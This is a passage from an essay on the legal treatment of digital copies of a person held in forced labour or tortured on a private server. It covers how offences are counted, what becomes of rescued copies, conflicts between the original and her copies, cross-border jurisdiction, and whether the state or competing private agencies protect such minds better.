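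A footnote in *Sims and Vulnerability* suggests monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories. A thousand workers at ten times human speed need roughly as much computing as ten thousand copies at ordinary speed, so their electricity use might expose the employee. The tortured copy needs about a ten-thousandth as much computing and would be harder to detect this way. American police would also need a warrant for some kinds of monitoring. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that agents had searched a house when they pointed a heat sensor at it to detect lamps used to grow cannabis.

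Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would go much further. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers, because otherwise someone could create, imprison and murder people entirely inside a machine. They suggest a counterpart to child protection services for digital minds. They also remark that software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". This directly states the idea behind a copying offence, but they give it only one sentence and don't define a crime.

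Searching a computer that runs Ana means searching her mind. An inspector might read her memories to find out whether she is a captive, but she may value her privacy more than the check. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access, report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection, and anyone could examine its source code. However, a mind that can recognise cruelty might itself be a protected mind, and making it forget is a reset, so it would have to agree. A defence lawyer also could not cross-examine an inspector that remembered nothing of the inspection, so its report should be enough to justify a warrant but not a conviction.

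In a milder inspection, officers would check only whether a machine is running a protected mind and whether that mind can reach an outside helpline. They would look further only if it couldn't. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object first to a neutral decision-maker. A hosting company would probably have the same right to object first, and could use the delay to delete its victims. The Court said officers could guard a hotel's register until the hearing, and they could guard a server too. These measures don't solve the problem of encryption, which Bostrom and Shulman concede might make some things easier to hide.

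### How many offences

Suppose the police find the server on the thirtieth day with its records intact. By then the workers have lived through a combined 300,000 subjective days, and he has tortured the other copy on 30 days. The number of charges depends on what counts as one offence.

The table assumes five years in prison for holding a worker in forced labour and ten years for torture, and leaves out the charge for copying the file. An offender serves concurrent sentences at the same time, so the longest one sets his total time in prison, and serves consecutive sentences one after another.

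| What counts as one offence | Charges | Concurrent sentence | Consecutive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of crime against copies from one snapshot | 2 | 10 years | 15 years |
| Each instance | 1,001 | 10 years | 5,010 years |
| Each instance, with a new count after every reset | 1,030 | 10 years | 5,300 years |
| Each subjective day | 300,030 | 10 years | 1,500,300 years |

Counting by snapshot is simple, but it treats a man who enslaves a thousand people like a man who enslaves one. The statute should instead state that each instance counts as a separate offence. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), a man had driven two women across a state line in the same car for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that he had committed one offence, because Congress had not clearly made transporting each woman a separate offence. Without clear wording in the statute, the employee could make the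 same argument if he started all thousand workers with one command.

Arbel and his colleagues propose another way to count, which works better for counting defendants than victims. They want the law to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent it is meant to deter. Under that test, a thousand workers who all want what Ana wants might count as a single agent, even though each is locked up separately. For AI systems, the court would use the unit that the expert committee had already chosen.

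The days a victim experiences are a poor unit for counting charges. In *Crepps v Durden* (1777), an English court held that a baker who sold several hot loaves on one Sunday had broken the Sunday trading law once, not once per loaf. Detention is similarly one continuing offence, however long it lasts. But the time a victim experiences should affect the sentence. Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on its objective or its subjective duration. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation. A contributor to *Welfare and felt duration*, an online discussion, imagines two identical brains that go through the same events, one twice as fast for half as long, and argues that any plausible theory must give equal value to their pleasures and pains. That seems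 right for torture, so a torturer who runs a copy twice as fast for half as long should not get a shorter sentence.

Offences are harder to count when a copy is reset. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, restoring an earlier state can end one accumulated history and begin a successor, at least in a system that meets the paper's condition for consciousness. On that view there were thirty victims, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that to charge thirty offences. A man who beats his wife on thirty days commits thirty assaults against one woman, and the employee likewise attacked someone on thirty days, whether or not it was the same victim each time.

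The employee might answer that he ran the same commands from the same starting state each time, so there was only one day of pain, which he replayed. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. He and Shulman apply this to programs, so that two runs produce twice as much experience as one. Some people disagree, and regard perfectly synchronised copies as one individual in two places. But if the law took that view of replays, someone could repeat the same torture for years without committing another crime. Bostrom also argues that unreliable or partly parallel hardware can produce a fractional number of experiences. Courts should count the runs in the server's records, because they can't convict anyone of a fraction of an offence.

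Concurrent sentences add nothing for the other 999 workers, while consecutive ones add up to more years than any offender can serve. English judges already adjust the total so that it is proportionate to the offending as a whole. Spain counts every offence but caps the time served. In 2007 a Spanish court sentenced two of the men responsible for the Madrid train bombings to nearly 43,000 years each, of which they could serve at most 40 by law. The Spanish approach is a good model for copies because every victim gets a verdict, and with it a claim to compensation. The court need not hear a thousand witnesses tell nearly the same story. In some English cases with many counts, a jury can try a sample and a judge can decide the rest.

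### What to do with rescued copies

Investigators normally copy a suspect's disks and examine the copy to avoid altering the original. Here that would mean copying a thousand people without their consent. The law could let police make one sealed snapshot as evidence, ban anyone from running it without the copy's agreement, and require its deletion after the last appeal. The workers are victims and witnesses, so the police can't just store them like other evidence.

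**Keeping them running** should be the default. A court could end the abuse within minutes by giving the workers control of their surroundings, slowing them to human speed and telling them the truth. Most of them need advisers rather than guardians. Neither Ana nor the hosting company should choose the advisers, because both have interests of their own. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) suggest that every AI person could name an agent in advance to represent it while it is switched off. Each worker may remember that Ana named her sister as her agent. The worker probably trusts the sister too, but the sister may put Ana first, so the worker should be able to choose someone else.

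**Pausing seized copies** costs little beyond the electricity to store them. Alexander and Simon argue that under American law, a pause that preserves a mind's weights and state restricts its liberty but not its right to continued existence. They compare it to dreamless sleep and think it may be a smaller loss for the mind, since sleepers still age. But they say a pause that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, so they want regular reviews at which the government might have to justify continuing the pause.

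Their argument concerns AI systems that endanger people, and the government would have much less reason to pause the workers, who endanger nobody. Pausing them for ten years because the police have no budget would be indefensible even if they feel nothing while paused, since everyone they remember will have grown ten years older.

**Moving the copies** to another computer raises few new problems if each copy agrees and the old process ends. Bostrom and Shulman think a transfer between computers can give a mind what it wants from survival. If the employee's server is failing, an adviser may have to decide before anyone can explain the choice to a thousand people.

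**Deleting them** would be the cheapest option, but the law should treat deleting a worker's only record as killing. Ana still exists, but she doesn't have the worker's 300 days of memories or the friendships it may have made with other workers, so nobody else can continue its life. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI system that matters morally is comparable to killing an animal, and leaves the question open. For a worker, a human death is the closer comparison. Deleting a running process but keeping its complete state only pauses the worker, because it can be restored.

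The official's argument is stronger for a copy that ran for only one second, since almost all of it survives in Ana. Philosophers who think psychological continuity is what matters might say that the copy lost only that second. But courts don't rank killings of humans by how many memories the victim had, and an exception for short lives would benefit anyone who deletes workers every hour. A judge could take the short life into account in the sentence.

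*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that deleting a digital mind can also harm the people around it. It gives the hypothetical case of a "digital elder" that keeps a community's history and has advised it for generations. Deleting the elder would harm the community whether or not the elder could feel pain. This is a good reason to let friends and relatives be heard before a deletion, but it can't be the main reason for banning one, because the victims who most need protection are those nobody knows about.

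Some rescued copies may ask to be deleted. A worker may feel that Ana is living its life and that it has no place in the world. Countries that permit assisted dying generally require a voluntary and considered request, and many also require grave illness or unbearable suffering. For a copy, experts should first check that the employee didn't edit in the wish to die. The court should then offer the copy a real home and a long pause with a fixed date for waking, since a pause, unlike deletion, can be undone. If the copy still wants to be deleted after a waiting period measured in its own time, there is a strong case for respecting its wish. Once it controls its own hardware, it won't need the court's permission. Neither Ana nor another worker should be able to request deletion on its behalf.

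### Who pays for the computing

The offender should pay first. American courts must already order people convicted of forced labour to compensate their victims for the value of the work. If the employee sold each worker's 2,400 hours at $20 an hour, he owes each of them $48,000. At Sudia's figure of $100 a month, that would pay for 40 years of hosting a mind. The figure is only an assumption, however, and the employee may have spent the money.

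Alexander and Simon mention a possible right to the energy an AI person needs to exist, similar to the human rights to food and water, but don't endorse it. Without some public support, a court that freed the workers could leave them to be shut down at the end of the month. A levy on hosting companies could pay for the first few years, until the copies find work.

An unlimited promise to support copies would be dangerous, because someone could start a million of them and leave the public to support them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net would need rules on digital reproduction in the short run. Those rules should apply to the people who make the copies, because withholding support from rescued copies to discourage kidnappers would punish the victims.

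### Conflicts between Ana and her copies

When the workers are free, 1,001 people or more will remember being Ana, and each will expect to go home.

**Name and identity.** Ana should keep her passport, accounts and legal identity, since she has done nothing to lose them, but she will have to change every password because the copies know them all. Each copy needs its own identity. It could go on calling itself Ana, since many people share a name, but it shouldn't sign as her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share some rights and responsibilities, for example in a reputation. That might suit a group of copies who choose to trade together, but Ana shouldn't answer for the conduct of a thousand people she has never met.

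**Property.** Ana should keep what she owned, and the copies should seek compensation from the employee. Each copy remembers earning Ana's savings as clearly as she does, but if she had $200,000 and a court divided it equally among her and the thousand copies, each would get less than $200. That would ruin Ana and hardly help the copies. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't owe her debts. They may still hurt her financially, because a thousand people with her skills are now looking for work.

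Suppose Ana has a husband and a young daughter. The workers love them too, but no court could recognise a thousand people as the girl's mothers. Ana should remain her legal parent, and a judge could allow a copy some contact if it would be good for the child, as judges sometimes do for a former step-parent. The husband is married to Ana alone. If he leaves her for one of the copies, she has only the legal remedies available to anyone whose husband leaves.

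**Private memories.** Ana's life before the snapshot is also part of each copy's past, and one of them may want to write a memoir. In *Argyll v Argyll* (1967), an English court stopped the Duke of Argyll from publishing secrets that he and the Duchess had shared during their marriage. Ana and her copies could likewise each have a right to stop the others from publishing intimate facts from before the split. They should still be free to confide in a friend or a therapist, since otherwise a copy could never speak honestly about its own childhood. Ana must not be able to have a copy's memories of that time erased, because that would damage the person who holds them.

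Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, so that nobody gains by mass-producing supporters. This is a good reason, but the copies didn't choose to be made. A waiting period before they could vote would remove much of the incentive without excluding them permanently.

### Servers abroad

The employee might be in Manchester, rent a server in another country and sell the work in a third. Any of these countries could reasonably claim jurisdiction, as could the country of Ana's nationality, but the difficulty is reaching the copies in time.

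Since 2018 American law has let investigators with a warrant require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. But handing over a running copy's data creates another copy without helping the first. Under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001, one country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. If the foreign company preserved the files but left the copies working at ten times human speed, they would experience another 600 days of work in those 60 days. An order for digital minds would have to stop the abuse as well as preserve the evidence.

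Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A country that regards copies as ordinary software would refuse to extradite, and could attract business by doing so. Universal jurisdiction might partly solve this. It lets a country try certain crimes committed anywhere, even if neither the accused nor the victim has any link to that country. States have long accepted it for piracy, and many now accept it for slavery, torture and war crimes. The UN torture convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, but it doesn't cover private torturers like the employee.

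Slavery is a better basis for universal jurisdiction than torture, because a private person can commit it. As Alexander and Simon note, the bans on slavery and torture bind every state, whether or not it has ratified a treaty. But governments agreed to those bans to protect human beings, and a court that applied them to copies on its own would be extending a crime by analogy. Universal jurisdiction also depends on wide agreement that the conduct is criminal, and that agreement is missing while some legislatures still deny AI any legal status.

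A more modest rule could start with one country. American courts can try someone for forced labour committed abroad if he is American or is in the United States. If Congress extended the underlying offences to copies, police could arrest the employee when he changed planes in New York. His server would still be out of reach, but he might unlock it in return for a shorter sentence.

The rescued copies may also have no nationality, because they were started on a foreign machine and have no birth certificate. Alexander and Simon warn that governments might deport stateless AI persons instead of dealing with them. Under the 1961 convention on statelessness, a country must treat an abandoned baby found on its territory as born there to parents of its own nationality, unless there is proof to the contrary. A similar rule could give a copy the nationality of the country where its rescuers found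 it.

### Competing protectors or a central authority

Most of these remedies rely on the state. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski doubts that a central authority would protect emulated minds well.

1. You are extremely vulnerable to someone if you need a thing in order to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it.
2. Emulations are vulnerable in this way to whoever controls their hardware.
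3. Whether it is permissible to create anyone so vulnerable depends on how the people with power over them are likely to behave.
4. Most people are mainly self-interested, and so are the officials who would license, inspect and punish them.
5. Emulations will therefore be safer if protecting them is profitable and they can leave a protector who fails them.

For the third step, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but implants a device that lets one man alter the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. The man could accept if everyone were perfectly just, because he would never misuse the device, but accepting would be monstrous if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether he may accept depends on the institutions around them.

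For the fourth step, he looks at institutions that already protect vulnerable people. Interest groups could capture a licensing system. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Voters could in theory correct these failures, but most know little about policy and might not care about emulations.

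Chomanski would instead let emulations buy protection from competing agencies and choose their own citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each is a potential customer. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

This would work quite well for Ana, who has an income and can compare hosts, but badly for the workers, who can't contact or pay an agency. An agency that broke into private servers to look for customers would also need as much supervision as any police force. It would have even less to gain from helping the tortured copy, which has never earned anything. Chomanski admits that countries might compete to attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and he isn't sure how to prevent it. This is a serious weakness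 because the captor chooses where a hidden copy runs.

His evidence against central protection is also limited. Even if investigations don't improve children's lives on average, children might be less safe if nobody could investigate. Bostrom and Shulman's case for public enforcement starts from victims whom someone creates and mistreats entirely inside a private computer, hidden from the market. Only a public authority is likely to have both the right to search that computer and a duty to help someone who can't pay.

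But Chomanski's doubts about officials are reasonable. A government that could look inside every machine able to hold a mind could also use that access to copy dissidents. Judges should therefore control the searches, and organisations outside the government should be able to check how officials carry them out. Emulations should still choose their own hosts and advisers, as he proposes.

Chomanski's proposal to let outsiders sue could help with human copies too. American law already lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. A similar reward might persuade one of the employee's customers to report him. The danger, which Chomanski sees in his own proposal, is that people who profit from finding abused emulations would want some to exist. The reward should come from the offender's assets, and nobody who helped to make or hold the copies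 should receive it.
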